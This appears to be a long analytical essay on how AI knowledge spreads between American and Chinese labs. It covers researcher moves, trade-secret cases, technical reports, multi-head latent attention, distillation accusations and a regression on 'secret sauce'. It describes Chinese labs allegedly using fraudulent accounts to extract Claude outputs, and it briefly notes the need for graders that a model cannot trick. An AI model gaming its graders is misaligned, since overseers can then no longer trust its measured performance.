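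Researchers like Wu and Yao could take American know-how to China only because they had first gone to work in the United States. If fewer Chinese researchers arrive now, fewer will be able to return with inside knowledge in the 2030s. In the short run, however, more could return if the conditions that discourage newcomers also persuade researchers already in American labs to go home.

Simon (2026), in *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest*, argues that openness has been the American system's main strength and that recent policies have made it less open. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019. These policies may make it harder for American know-how to reach China, but they also deprive American labs of the people who produce much of it.

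### Non-compete clauses and trade secrets

California makes it unusually easy to change jobs. State law has long voided non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival, and since 2024 it has explicitly voided those signed in other states too. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so a researcher can leave one and start at the other almost at once. Chinese law lets employers bar senior staff and others who know trade secrets from joining a competitor for up to two years, provided they pay compensation. Judging by the law alone, researchers should move more slowly between Chinese labs than between Californian ones.

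Researchers in California still have to protect their former employer's trade secrets. In September 2025 xAI sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI had hired its employees to get source code and methods for building data centres. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, mainly because xAI had alleged little about OpenAI's own conduct, as opposed to the employees'. The judge allowed xAI to file a new version. Apple is also suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff. According to Axios, Apple alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to extract confidential information from Apple employees it was considering hiring.

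The criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, is much stronger evidence because a San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about Google's AI chips and the software that connects them into supercomputers, while secretly working with technology companies in China.

A lawsuit alone doesn't prove that a valuable secret exists, because a company might sue to frighten its staff out of leaving or to slow down a competitor. Ding's conviction does show that Google had secrets worth stealing and that they got out, but not that they helped anyone build a better model. No leading Chinese model is known to have come from his work.

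The files Ding took also contain knowledge that people can't easily carry in their heads. If ordinary job changes spread everything important within months, there would be little reason to risk prison for documents about chips and cluster software. His case therefore counts against the broadest version of Raschka's claim, although it fits a narrower one about research ideas. Court cases can't show how often ideas leak, because a researcher who remembers what worked and mentions it to new colleagues will rarely end up in court.

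### Chinese limits on travel

China restricts movement more directly. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because officials feared they would reveal confidential information. Some DeepSeek employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. In March 2026 China reportedly stopped two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed the company's sale to Meta.

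These measures suggest that Chinese officials think their own labs have knowledge worth protecting. The measures do little to stop Tencent or ByteDance from recruiting in California, but they may put off some recruits, because a researcher who takes a job in Beijing has to consider whether they will still be able to leave.

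## What do the labs publish, and what do they keep secret?

Few researchers are known to have moved from American labs to Chinese ones, so American know-how must mostly reach China in other ways. The easiest is through published research, but the leading American labs have largely stopped publishing how they build their best models, while most Chinese labs still explain theirs in detail. From publications, at least, American labs can learn more from Chinese labs than the reverse.

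### Technical reports and system cards

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report on its flagship model, gives enough detail for another lab to reproduce most of the architecture. V4 Pro is a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek specifies 61 layers, each with 384 small networks called routed experts, and a router that sends each token to six of them, so only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time. The company also names its optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the parameters) and gives the learning rates and batch size.

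Readers can estimate the compute from these figures. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. V4 Pro trained on 33 trillion tokens, which works out to about 10²⁵ operations, three times as many as for its predecessor, V3. For V3, DeepSeek also published the chip-hours used in the final training, 2.788 million on Nvidia's H800 chips (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024).

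The most useful part for a competitor may be the account of what went wrong. While DeepSeek was training V4, the prediction error sometimes jumped, and going back to an earlier save fixed this only for a while. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse. It capped these values. It also chose the experts using a slightly older copy of the model's parameters, but only after a jump, because this slowed training by about 20%. DeepSeek says it doesn't fully understand why these methods work, but a rival can now use them without repeating the failures.

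Moonshot was similarly frank in *Kimi K2* (2025). In a test run with an optimiser called Muon, some numbers inside the model's attention layers grew past 1,000, which can ruin a run. Moonshot added a rule that kept them below 100, then trained K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens without any jumps in the error. But both reports mostly cover problems the labs solved and contain little about designs they abandoned.

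American system cards contain very little about how models are trained. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data. OpenAI is just as general about GPT-5.6. OpenAI withheld the size, hardware and training method of GPT-4 in 2023, and secrecy about flagship models has since become normal among the leading American labs. According to the Fable 5 *System Card*, Anthropic also uses safeguards, invisible to the user, to limit the model's help with building pre-training pipelines, large training clusters and AI chips.

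System cards instead report what a model can do and how the company tested its safety. OpenAI, for example, expanded its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify how its alignment tests worked. DeepSeek's V4 report has no chapter on safety testing. American labs are therefore more open on this subject, but a competitor can't build a stronger model from a description of safety tests.

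European law has made American labs disclose a little more. The EU's AI Act requires developers to summarise their training content, and OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers the types and quantities of data. This requirement does not cover the training method, which labs can still keep secret.

### What Chinese labs hold back

Chinese labs are secretive about data too. DeepSeek lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents among its sources, but doesn't publish the documents or the proportion from each source. Moonshot reveals a little more, including a comparison of ways to teach a model facts from the same text. A model trained ten times on the original text scored 23.8% on a factual quiz, while one trained once on each of ten rewrites scored 28.9%. Any lab can copy the idea, but it has to build its own collection of rewritten text.

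Chinese companies also reportedly now keep some of their best models closed. ByteDance does this, and Alibaba has not released the weights of some of its largest models, such as Qwen3-Max. In an essay translated as Huxiu's *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), the analysts Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who visited 14 Chinese AI companies and organisations that year, call ByteDance the biggest exception to the country's open culture.

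DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still release the weights of their flagship models, but Moonshot attaches conditions. *Kimi K3*, an outside inventory, found that the company had published six engineering projects under permissive licences but put a more restrictive licence on the model's weights. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, some weeks after the model itself.

A company can keep its models closed and still publish research. ByteDance researchers published hyper-connections, a way of widening the path that carries information between a model's layers. DeepSeek found that the original design often made training unstable, fixed the problem and used the new version in V4.

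ByteDance has more money and compute than its domestic rivals and a chatbot with 100 million daily users, so it needs the attention that open weights bring less than they do. If this is why it stays closed, other Chinese labs may close their models as they grow. Lambert said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that he expected open releases to continue for a few years, but thought the cost of research would eventually force the industry to consolidate.

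### How one idea spread

DeepSeek published multi-head latent attention (MLA) with its V2 model in May 2024, and other labs adopted it. MLA is designed to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text.

A language model produces one token at a time. For each new token, an attention layer compares a list of numbers called a query with another list, called a key, for every earlier token. The better a key matches, the more of that token's value, a third list, the layer mixes into its result. Each layer does this many times in parallel, in separate heads with their own keys and values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the program stores them in the KV cache, which grows with every token and can fill a chip's memory when the text is long.

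Other researchers had already saved memory by making several heads share keys and values, but *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that this made the models somewhat worse. DeepSeek compressed the information instead. If **h** is the layer's input for one token, the model computes

**c** = W₁**h**, and later **k** = W₂**c** and **v** = W₃**c**

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are matrices learned in training. The program stores only the short list **c**, which contains what the model needs to rebuild the keys **k** and values **v** for all the heads. It also stores a small extra key, shared by all the heads, that records the token's position.

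The dimensions in the V3 report show how much this saves. V3 has 61 layers with 128 heads each, and each head's key and value vectors have 128 numbers apiece. The compressed list has 512 numbers and the position key has 64.

| | Standard attention | MLA |
|---|---|---|
| Stored numbers per token, one layer | 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 | 512 + 64 = 576 |
| Stored numbers per token, all 61 layers | 1,998,848 | 35,136 |
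| Memory per token, at 2 bytes a number | 4.0 MB | 70 KB |
| Memory for a text of 128,000 tokens | 512 GB | 9 GB |

MLA makes the cache 57 times smaller than standard attention does. With standard attention, a single long conversation would fill the memory of more than six H800 chips, which have 80 GB each.

The 57-fold figure overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because many of its competitors were already using shared keys and values. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) compares V3's 70 KB per token with 192 to 328 KB for models that share keys and values, which is 2.7 to 4.7 times as much. The researchers could not demonstrate the benefit in their own tests because they had trouble with the software for running MLA. Even when a lab publishes the equations, other people need engineering skill to use them.

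Moonshot had that skill, and it improved on DeepSeek's design as well as copying it. In its K2 report, published 14 months after V2, Moonshot says the architecture resembles DeepSeek-V3's and compares the two side by side. K2 has the same number of layers and also uses MLA, but Moonshot raised the number of experts from 256 to 384 and halved the number of attention heads. Its experiments showed that doubling the heads reduced the prediction error by only 0.5% to 1.2%, while adding 83% to the computation needed to run the model on long texts.

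Z.ai's GLM-5 and Ant Group's Ling-2.5 also use MLA, according to Azhar and Petrovic. *Towards Economical Inference* (2025), a paper from outside the big labs, describes a way to convert existing models to MLA.

In V4, DeepSeek replaced MLA with newer ways of compressing the cache, and it was still publishing on the subject in September 2026 (*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*). Its rivals still borrow from it. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* shows that 24 of the 93 layers in Moonshot's K3 use a form of MLA. In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot replaced these with a newer DeepSeek design that selects at most 2,048 earlier tokens for each new one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash combines attention methods from DeepSeek and Moonshot with DeepSeek's version of hyper-connections.

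Chinese labs also use American ideas when they are published. V4's cap on extreme values comes from a 2025 OpenAI publication, and Raschka finds essentially the same compressed expert layers in K3 as in Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open model from Nvidia. Outsiders can't tell how many of the closed American labs use MLA or something like it, but those labs can read DeepSeek's papers, so published Chinese ideas should not leave them at a disadvantage for long.

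### The method behind o1

OpenAI released a preview of its reasoning model o1 in September 2024. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning (training on graded attempts) and that the model improved with more time to think. It did not publish the details of its training method, and it hid the model's full reasoning from users.

DeepSeek published R1 and a paper on its method in January 2025, four months after OpenAI previewed o1. It had a working version by December 2024, when the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* described using an internal R1 model to produce training data for V3. The R1 paper also reports that grading every step of the reasoning and searching through many possible next steps did not work well for DeepSeek. Outsiders had suspected that o1 used something like these methods, so reporting the failures was useful to others.

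OpenAI's secret appears to have lasted about four months, but DeepSeek was unusually well prepared. It had published GRPO, the training algorithm it used for R1, before o1 came out. OpenAI had also given away the most valuable hint by showing that the approach worked, because a lab that knows a problem has a solution can justify devoting months of compute to it. DeepSeek may also have learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models, although OpenAI made this harder by hiding the full reasoning.

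OpenAI also had the method for some time before the public saw o1, so its real head start was longer than four months. In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI announced o3, a stronger reasoning model. So DeepSeek had found a way to make reasoning models but was still behind.

### Companies that started late

If published work contains most of what a lab needs, a company with money and good engineers should be able to start late and catch up quickly. Several Chinese companies have tried. In November 2025, Lambert wrote that some labs with top-tier benchmark results had started building large models only after DeepSeek's success, and that many Chinese companies had come close to the best open models in just six months (quoted in Willison, 2025).

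Xiaomi, better known for phones, released its first MiMo models in 2025. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that within a year these models accounted for almost a fifth of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. That share measures popularity, and a cheap model can be popular without being especially capable. According to Azhar and Petrovic, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Pro uses two efficiency techniques that DeepSeek published in 2024.

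Gul also cites the food-delivery company Meituan, whose LongCat 2.0 reached the top three on OpenRouter in the month of its release. He dates Meituan's entry to June 2026, which makes this seem more surprising than it is. Lambert had already named Meituan as a lab to watch in November 2025, so the company had at least half a year of experience by June 2026.

These cases are good evidence that nobody can monopolise the knowledge needed to reach the open-weight frontier. They are weaker evidence of how the newcomers got it. Xiaomi is one of the companies that hired core researchers from DeepSeek, so it did not have to rely on papers alone. New labs can also train on the outputs of open models. The cases are also skewed towards successes, because companies that spent the same money and failed to catch up get little attention.

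None of the newcomers is known to have overtaken the leading American labs. A company can apparently go from nothing to the open frontier in about six months, yet the best Chinese labs have spent much longer trying to close the remaining gap of four to eight months. Closing it could require secrets, or it could equally require more chips.

### Aschenbrenner's case for secrets

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024 that the lead in AI would increasingly depend on secrets. Until a couple of years earlier, he wrote in the *Lock Down the Labs* section of *Situational Awareness*, labs had published everything, so ideas spread easily and many companies had fairly good models, which differed mostly because of money and cluster size. The leading labs had since stopped publishing, he said, and almost all important progress now took place inside them. He therefore expected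 the gaps between labs, and between the US and China, to grow much wider.

Aschenbrenner also estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold every year. If American labs could keep several years of such progress to themselves, the advantage would be equivalent to having 10 to 100 times as much compute. Some secrets might matter even more. He thought that labs would soon run out of useful text to train on and that extra chips would not get them past this "data wall". They would need a new method, perhaps based on reinforcement learning, and a country without it would be stuck.

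He answered the problem of researchers changing jobs by comparing AI labs with trading firms. People in that industry had told him that an hour's conversation with a competitor could destroy their firm's advantage, yet such firms keep their secrets. He estimated that only dozens of people at an AI lab need to know how to implement any given breakthrough, and said the lab could vet and monitor them. This is a serious objection to Raschka, because it means secrets can survive in an industry where people change employers.

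Aschenbrenner was right about reinforcement learning and about American labs staying secretive. But the new method did not leave China stuck, because DeepSeek published its own version seven months after his essay. The gap between the countries has also stayed far smaller than he thought good security could make it. If better methods make compute three times as effective each year, a lab that learned every American method eight months late would need about 2.2 times as much compute, and one that learned them four months late about 1.5 times as much. A lab would need ten times as much only if it learned them two years late. American labs also have far more chips, so if their secrets were worth a tenfold advantage, their lead should be well over two years.

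Aschenbrenner could reply that the secrets leaked. He predicted that American labs would lose key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they improved their security, and he thought such leaks were the most likely way for China to stay competitive. A small gap is therefore compatible with his theory, and only evidence about how Chinese labs learned their methods can settle this. Theft is hard to rule out because no lab would cite a stolen document, but there is no public evidence that R1 relied on it. Anthropic, which has secrets of its own to protect, attributes the small gap to evasion of export controls and to distillation. However, Anthropic isn't neutral, because it is campaigning for stricter rules on both.

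The comparison with trading firms also has a weakness. Unlike a trading firm, which never shows its product to competitors, an AI lab sells access to its model and advertises what the model can do. OpenAI, for example, could not sell o1 without showing every other lab that reasoning models worked. DeepSeek publishes its methods even though it grew out of a trading firm.

But this applies only to methods that give a model a visible new ability. If a lab finds a way to train the same model with 30% less compute, competitors see nothing that would tell them to look for a new method. A lab could keep many such improvements secret for years, and they would add up. Aschenbrenner's argument is most convincing for secrets of this kind. Researchers can detect them only indirectly, by estimating how much of a model's performance can't be explained by its compute and the published methods.

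## How much do Chinese labs learn from the outputs of American models?

The leading American labs keep their methods secret but sell access to their models. This makes distillation possible, in which a lab puts questions to a rival's model and trains its own on the answers. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. American officials and companies say that Chinese labs distil American models anyway, on a huge scale. It is much less clear that distillation explains why Chinese models are only four to eight months behind.

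### How distillation works

In a typical small project, described in November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a smaller OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples in two languages to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Reuters came across the project in a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters also found that Chinese companies now write software to automate the process.

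The term originally meant something more exact. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and in the version of distillation that researchers described in 2015, the student learns to match all of the teacher's probabilities. If q(t) is the teacher's probability for token t and p(t) is the student's, training reduces

loss = −Σ q(t) log p(t)

Suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" a 90% chance of being the next word and "Sydney" 8%. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities learns both figures from one example. A lab that pays for access to the teacher sees only the word it picked, t*, so the loss becomes −log p(t*), and the student needs many more examples to learn the same thing. Lambert therefore prefers to describe today's practice as training on synthetic data, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

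A final answer also shows little about how the model reached it. The written reasoning is much more useful for training, but OpenAI hid most of it in o1, and Lambert thinks fear of distillation probably led Google to hide Gemini's. He told Grace Shao in *Nathan Lambert Reflects on China's AI Labs* that the biggest unknown was how often Chinese labs force models to reveal this reasoning rather than pay for ordinary answers.

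Distillation is most useful at the start of post-training. The student model picks up the teacher model's habits, sometimes including calling itself Claude, and learns how to set out a long piece of reasoning. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that it probably helps most when a lab moves into a field where its model is weak, such as advanced physics.

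In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model has to learn from its own attempts, which a teacher model can't produce for it. Producing them takes most of the compute. The lab also needs a wide range of tasks, graders that the model can't trick, and software that keeps thousands of chips busy, and it can't copy any of these from another model's answers. Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that these are the real bottlenecks and that the largest gains in ability come from reinforcement learning.

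A model trained only to imitate another is unlikely to surpass it, but a lab can add reinforcement learning and better data. Lambert recalls that Anthropic's mid-sized model, Claude Sonnet, was once ahead of the larger Opus, largely because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. A Chinese model first trained on the outputs of an American model could in principle surpass that model in the same way.

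### The accusations

OpenAI began raising the issue privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a memo to the House select committee on China on 12 February 2026, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs' work (Taipei Times, 2026).

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The table adds a rough token count, using Lambert's assumption of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange.

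| Lab | Exchanges with Claude | Estimated tokens | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5–4 billion | Reasoning, grading answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Agents, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding agents, tool use |

For comparison, Lambert's institute used about 20 billion tokens to teach its Olmo 3 model by example in post-training. MiniMax could have collected several times that amount. DeepSeek's share was so small that Lambert expected it to have a negligible effect on V4. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on Claude, so the true totals may be much higher.

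The US government took up the accusations in July 2026, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3, according to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made the broadest case so far in a joint advisory that names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy rather than a supplement to it.

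The advisory details which models each company allegedly used, but it doesn't estimate how much any Chinese model improved as a result. The agencies infer the importance of distillation from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a lab can spend a lot of effort on something that helps only a little. The advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3, although OpenAI released GPT-5 months after DeepSeek had published both. The agencies may mean later updates of the two models, but then the list doesn't help much to explain how DeepSeek made the original R1.

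### Replies and countermeasures

None of the three companies that Anthropic named had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* was published. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry called the September accusations "groundless" and credited the country's progress to scientific self-reliance. Chinese officials had been less dismissive at private talks in Chengdu in July, where they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft. They made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters.

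Randy Xia, who works at Moonshot, replied to Kratsios by joking that Moonshot must have set a world record by training a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July (华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). But Anthropic had announced Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3 came out. That might be enough time for a late round of post-training, but not for pre-training a model as large as K3, which usually takes months. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Moonshot could still have used older Claude models, which the agencies also list.

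American labs have responded by trying to make distillation harder. Anthropic has built programs to look for suspicious patterns of use, tightened its checks on new accounts, and begun sharing information with other labs. It is also working on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training without making them worse for ordinary customers. The three agencies similarly recommend that companies subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers.

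The US House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a bill on 22 April that would authorise sanctions on companies that distil American models without permission. The White House issued a memo on the subject the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Reuters still described distillation as legal in November.

### The main cause or one of several?

An official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said distillation was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

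Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) makes the fullest argument for the first view. It argues that compute is the most important ingredient of a frontier model. Chinese labs have far less of it, and Anthropic thinks their own innovations can't make up for the shortage. It concludes that they have stayed close through talent, loopholes in export controls and distillation. Anthropic believes the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it closed the loopholes and stopped the distillation.

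Compared with a lag of 4 to 8 months, this would be an increase of 4 to 20 months. But Anthropic doesn't say how much of the increase would come from distillation and how much from chips. Its argument also works by elimination, so it depends on the claim that Chinese innovation can't explain more. The paper does cite a former ByteDance researcher, who said that Chinese labs use distillation as a shortcut to avoid investing in their own data pipelines.

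Lambert and Millidge think this exaggerates how much distillation helps. Lambert accepts that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but says a lab would still have "a ton of work" to do to build anything like GLM-5.2 or K3. Training on a teacher model's answers sometimes makes the student model worse, and the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Lambert expects distillation to matter less as labs put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

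Millidge adds that a lab can train a reasoning model without using another model as a teacher. DeepSeek's R1 paper describes a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning applied directly to the pre-trained model, without any examples of reasoning. It was less efficient and behaved somewhat oddly, but it worked. This is strong evidence that DeepSeek understood the method. It doesn't prove complete independence, because so much text on the web now comes from American models that a lab can absorb some of it unintentionally.

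Like Anthropic, the sceptics have something at stake. Millidge works at Zyphra, an AI company that itself trains on other models' outputs, and Lambert worries that a crackdown would hurt academics and small companies that depend on the technique.

Anthropic's own numbers give some support to the sceptics. MiniMax had almost 90 times as many exchanges with Claude as DeepSeek did. If copying Claude were the main source of progress, MiniMax should have been well ahead, but two months later CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be the most capable Chinese model it had tested. The amount of known copying is a poor guide to which Chinese lab is best, though DeepSeek may have taken more from OpenAI or avoided detection better.

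### Evidence that could settle it

Uneven results are one possible sign of distillation, because a distilled model should come closest to the model it learned from in the skills its developers chose to copy, and fall behind elsewhere. K3 fits this pattern quite well. It was strong at the agentic and vision tasks that Moonshot had allegedly targeted, and much weaker at hacking, where American models refuse many requests and so give a distiller less to copy. But customers also care more about coding agents than about browser attacks, so a lab that did no distillation might have produced the same pattern.

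The next release, K3.1 Pro, is harder to explain by copying because by October it performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on UK AISI's simulated networks. General programming skill learned from Claude may have helped, but Moonshot probably had to develop much of the hacking ability itself.

Seeing what happens when Chinese labs lose access to American models would be more informative. If Anthropic is right, their lag should grow and stay larger. Millidge expects little damage. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent labs most and big technology companies least, because the big companies have better data of their own. If access really ended, researchers could test these predictions by checking whether Moonshot and Z.ai fell behind ByteDance and Alibaba, and whether they recovered.

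Nobody has yet run this test properly. The lag did not grow noticeably in the months after Anthropic announced its countermeasures, but access had not ended, since the three agencies say Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026. The US rule of November 2026 on computing power abroad makes the test harder, because if Chinese labs slow down in 2027, the cause may be a shortage of outputs from American models, of American chips, or of both.

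A lab could measure the effect of American models' outputs more cleanly by post-training two copies of the same base model with equal compute, one with those outputs and one without, and comparing them across many tasks. Chinese labs may well have done this privately, but none of the accused companies has published such a comparison for its flagship model.

### What copying implies about American know-how

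If the US official is right, American labs have valuable knowledge that Chinese labs lack. That knowledge is in their models as well as in their documents and their researchers' heads, and the labs can't keep it to themselves while they sell access to the models. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will soon stop selling developers access, because it is so basic to the business. Raschka would then be right that no company can keep its technology exclusive for long, but job changes would have little to do with it. American labs would owe part of their lead to proprietary knowledge, and would lose some of that advantage each time they released a model.

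If Lambert and Millidge are right, Chinese labs already know how to build such models, and they use distillation to save time and money. That fits Raschka's view better, because the difference between the labs would then be resources.

Even if distillation turned out to be very important, that would not prove that American labs have secret techniques. An answer from Claude also reflects the compute that Anthropic used in training, so a Chinese lab that can't buy enough chips can benefit from American labs' work. Lambert calls distillation a shortcut to more compute, and a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that it is attractive because labs can get repeated use out of one expensive query.

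The answers also reflect data that American labs paid for. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor earn billions of dollars by hiring experts in medicine, finance and other fields to solve problems and write down their reasoning. Millidge says American labs distil from humans in this way, while Chinese labs distil from American models because it is much cheaper. He sees no reason why China couldn't hire its own experts. Lambert expects American labs to pull ahead in law, healthcare and finance, because he doesn't think Chinese labs will pay for that data.

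Chinese labs also buy some of the same data as American labs, but later. A researcher in Beijing told Shao that American labs often buy a specialised data set with a period of exclusive use. Chinese labs wait two or three months for this period to end, then buy the data for a tenth or a twentieth of the price. Shao suggests that the wait accounts for part of the lag. If so, some of the apparent American lead in knowledge comes from paying for earlier access to data.

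Distillation also involves a delay, because labs can't copy a model before they have access to it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours, but collecting and filtering the answers and training on them takes longer. The lab also gets examples of what the American model can do, but not the method behind those abilities, so for the next new ability it has to invent a method itself or wait for another American release.

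American companies also learn from Chinese models, and can do so legally when the weights are open. Thinking Machines pre-trained its model Inkling independently but began post-training with data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. OpenAI and Anthropic have less to gain from this while their own models are stronger, although a weaker model can sometimes produce better training data than a stronger one.

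## How much of a model's performance comes from secret technique?

If a lab has valuable secrets, its models should outperform other labs' models of the same age and compute. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They found that some developers get far more out of their compute than others, but that the best models scored well mainly because they used more compute. The finding about the best models favours Raschka's view, but it depends partly on doubtful estimates of their compute, and the data leave out reasoning models, where OpenAI had its best-known secret.

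### The regression

The three MIT researchers took most of their models from a Hugging Face leaderboard for open-weight models and added closed models from other sources. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects, after correcting for lucky guesses. They then fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β₁ log₁₀(c) + δ + ν + ε

The left side is the log-odds of a model's score y. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2, so a gain of a few points counts for more near the top of the scale than in the middle. The right side divides the log-odds into parts:

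- β₀ is a constant.
- c is training compute, which the researchers calculated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. β₁ is the benefit of having ten times as much of it, and came out at 0.789.
- δ depends on when the developer released the model. All models from the same period share it, so it represents methods that spread through the whole field. It is zero for the first period, which ended in September 2023.
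- ν depends on who made the model and is the same for all of a developer's models. The researchers call this the "secret sauce". They measured it relative to a group of small developers, for which it is zero.
- ε is whatever remains for the individual model.

Log-odds are hard to interpret, so the researchers converted the coefficients into compute. If a developer's models score as though they had M times as much compute, the advantage is worth 0.789 × log₁₀(M) in log-odds. Setting this equal to the coefficient gives

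M = 10^(coefficient / 0.789)

For the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, δ was 0.692. Dividing by 0.789 gives 0.877, and 10^0.877 is 7.5, so a developer in the first period would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a score from the last one. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so shared methods improved by a factor of roughly 3.5 a year. But δ had already reached 0.702 in the middle period. Either shared progress stopped in the middle of 2024, which seems unlikely, or the estimate is too crude to show its timing.

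The same formula gives a compute factor for each developer. Microsoft's coefficient of 1.407, for example, becomes 10^1.78, or about 60.5.

| Developer | Country | Coefficient (ν) | Standard error | Compute factor (M) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | US | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | US | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60.5 |
| 01.AI | China | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | US | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | US | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10.5 |
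| Anthropic | US | 0.740 | 0.663 | 8.7 |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7.0 |
| Google | US | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6.2 |
| Meta | US | 0.535 | 0.278 | 4.8 |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2.3 |

The order is not what one would expect if secret technique decided which companies led the field. Nvidia and Microsoft come first, although neither made the best model of the period. The Chinese start-up 01.AI ranks above OpenAI and Anthropic, and Alibaba ranks above Google. DeepSeek, widely admired for its efficiency, comes last.

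### Compute explains 32% or 88%

According to the paper, compute explains about 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, but 88% of the estimated score of GPT-4.5, the best model in the data.

The 32% refers to differences among all the models. These differences are hard to attribute because the explanations overlap. For example, a rich developer may have both more compute and better methods. The researchers therefore calculated Shapley values by adding compute, period and developer to the regression in every possible order and averaging how much each one improved the fit. The developer explained between 14% and 34% of the variation, depending on which models the researchers included, and the period explained between 3% and 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% was specific to individual models.

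The 88% figure applies only to GPT-4.5, which had vastly more compute than a typical model in the data, so compute accounts for most of its score. Two ordinary models often have similar amounts of compute, so other factors explain more of the difference between them. For Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, compute's share was 77%. In their abstract, Mertens and colleagues describe these results as 80% to 90% of "performance differences" at the frontier. MIT FutureTech's *3 Questions* (2026), a short summary by their own institute, gives the figure as 80% to 90% of performance, which is closer to what they calculated.

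These shares also depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. The published coefficients reproduce both 77% and 88% if the starting point is about 10¹⁸ operations, a tiny amount for a language model. If it is 10²² operations, the same coefficients give 52% and 81%.

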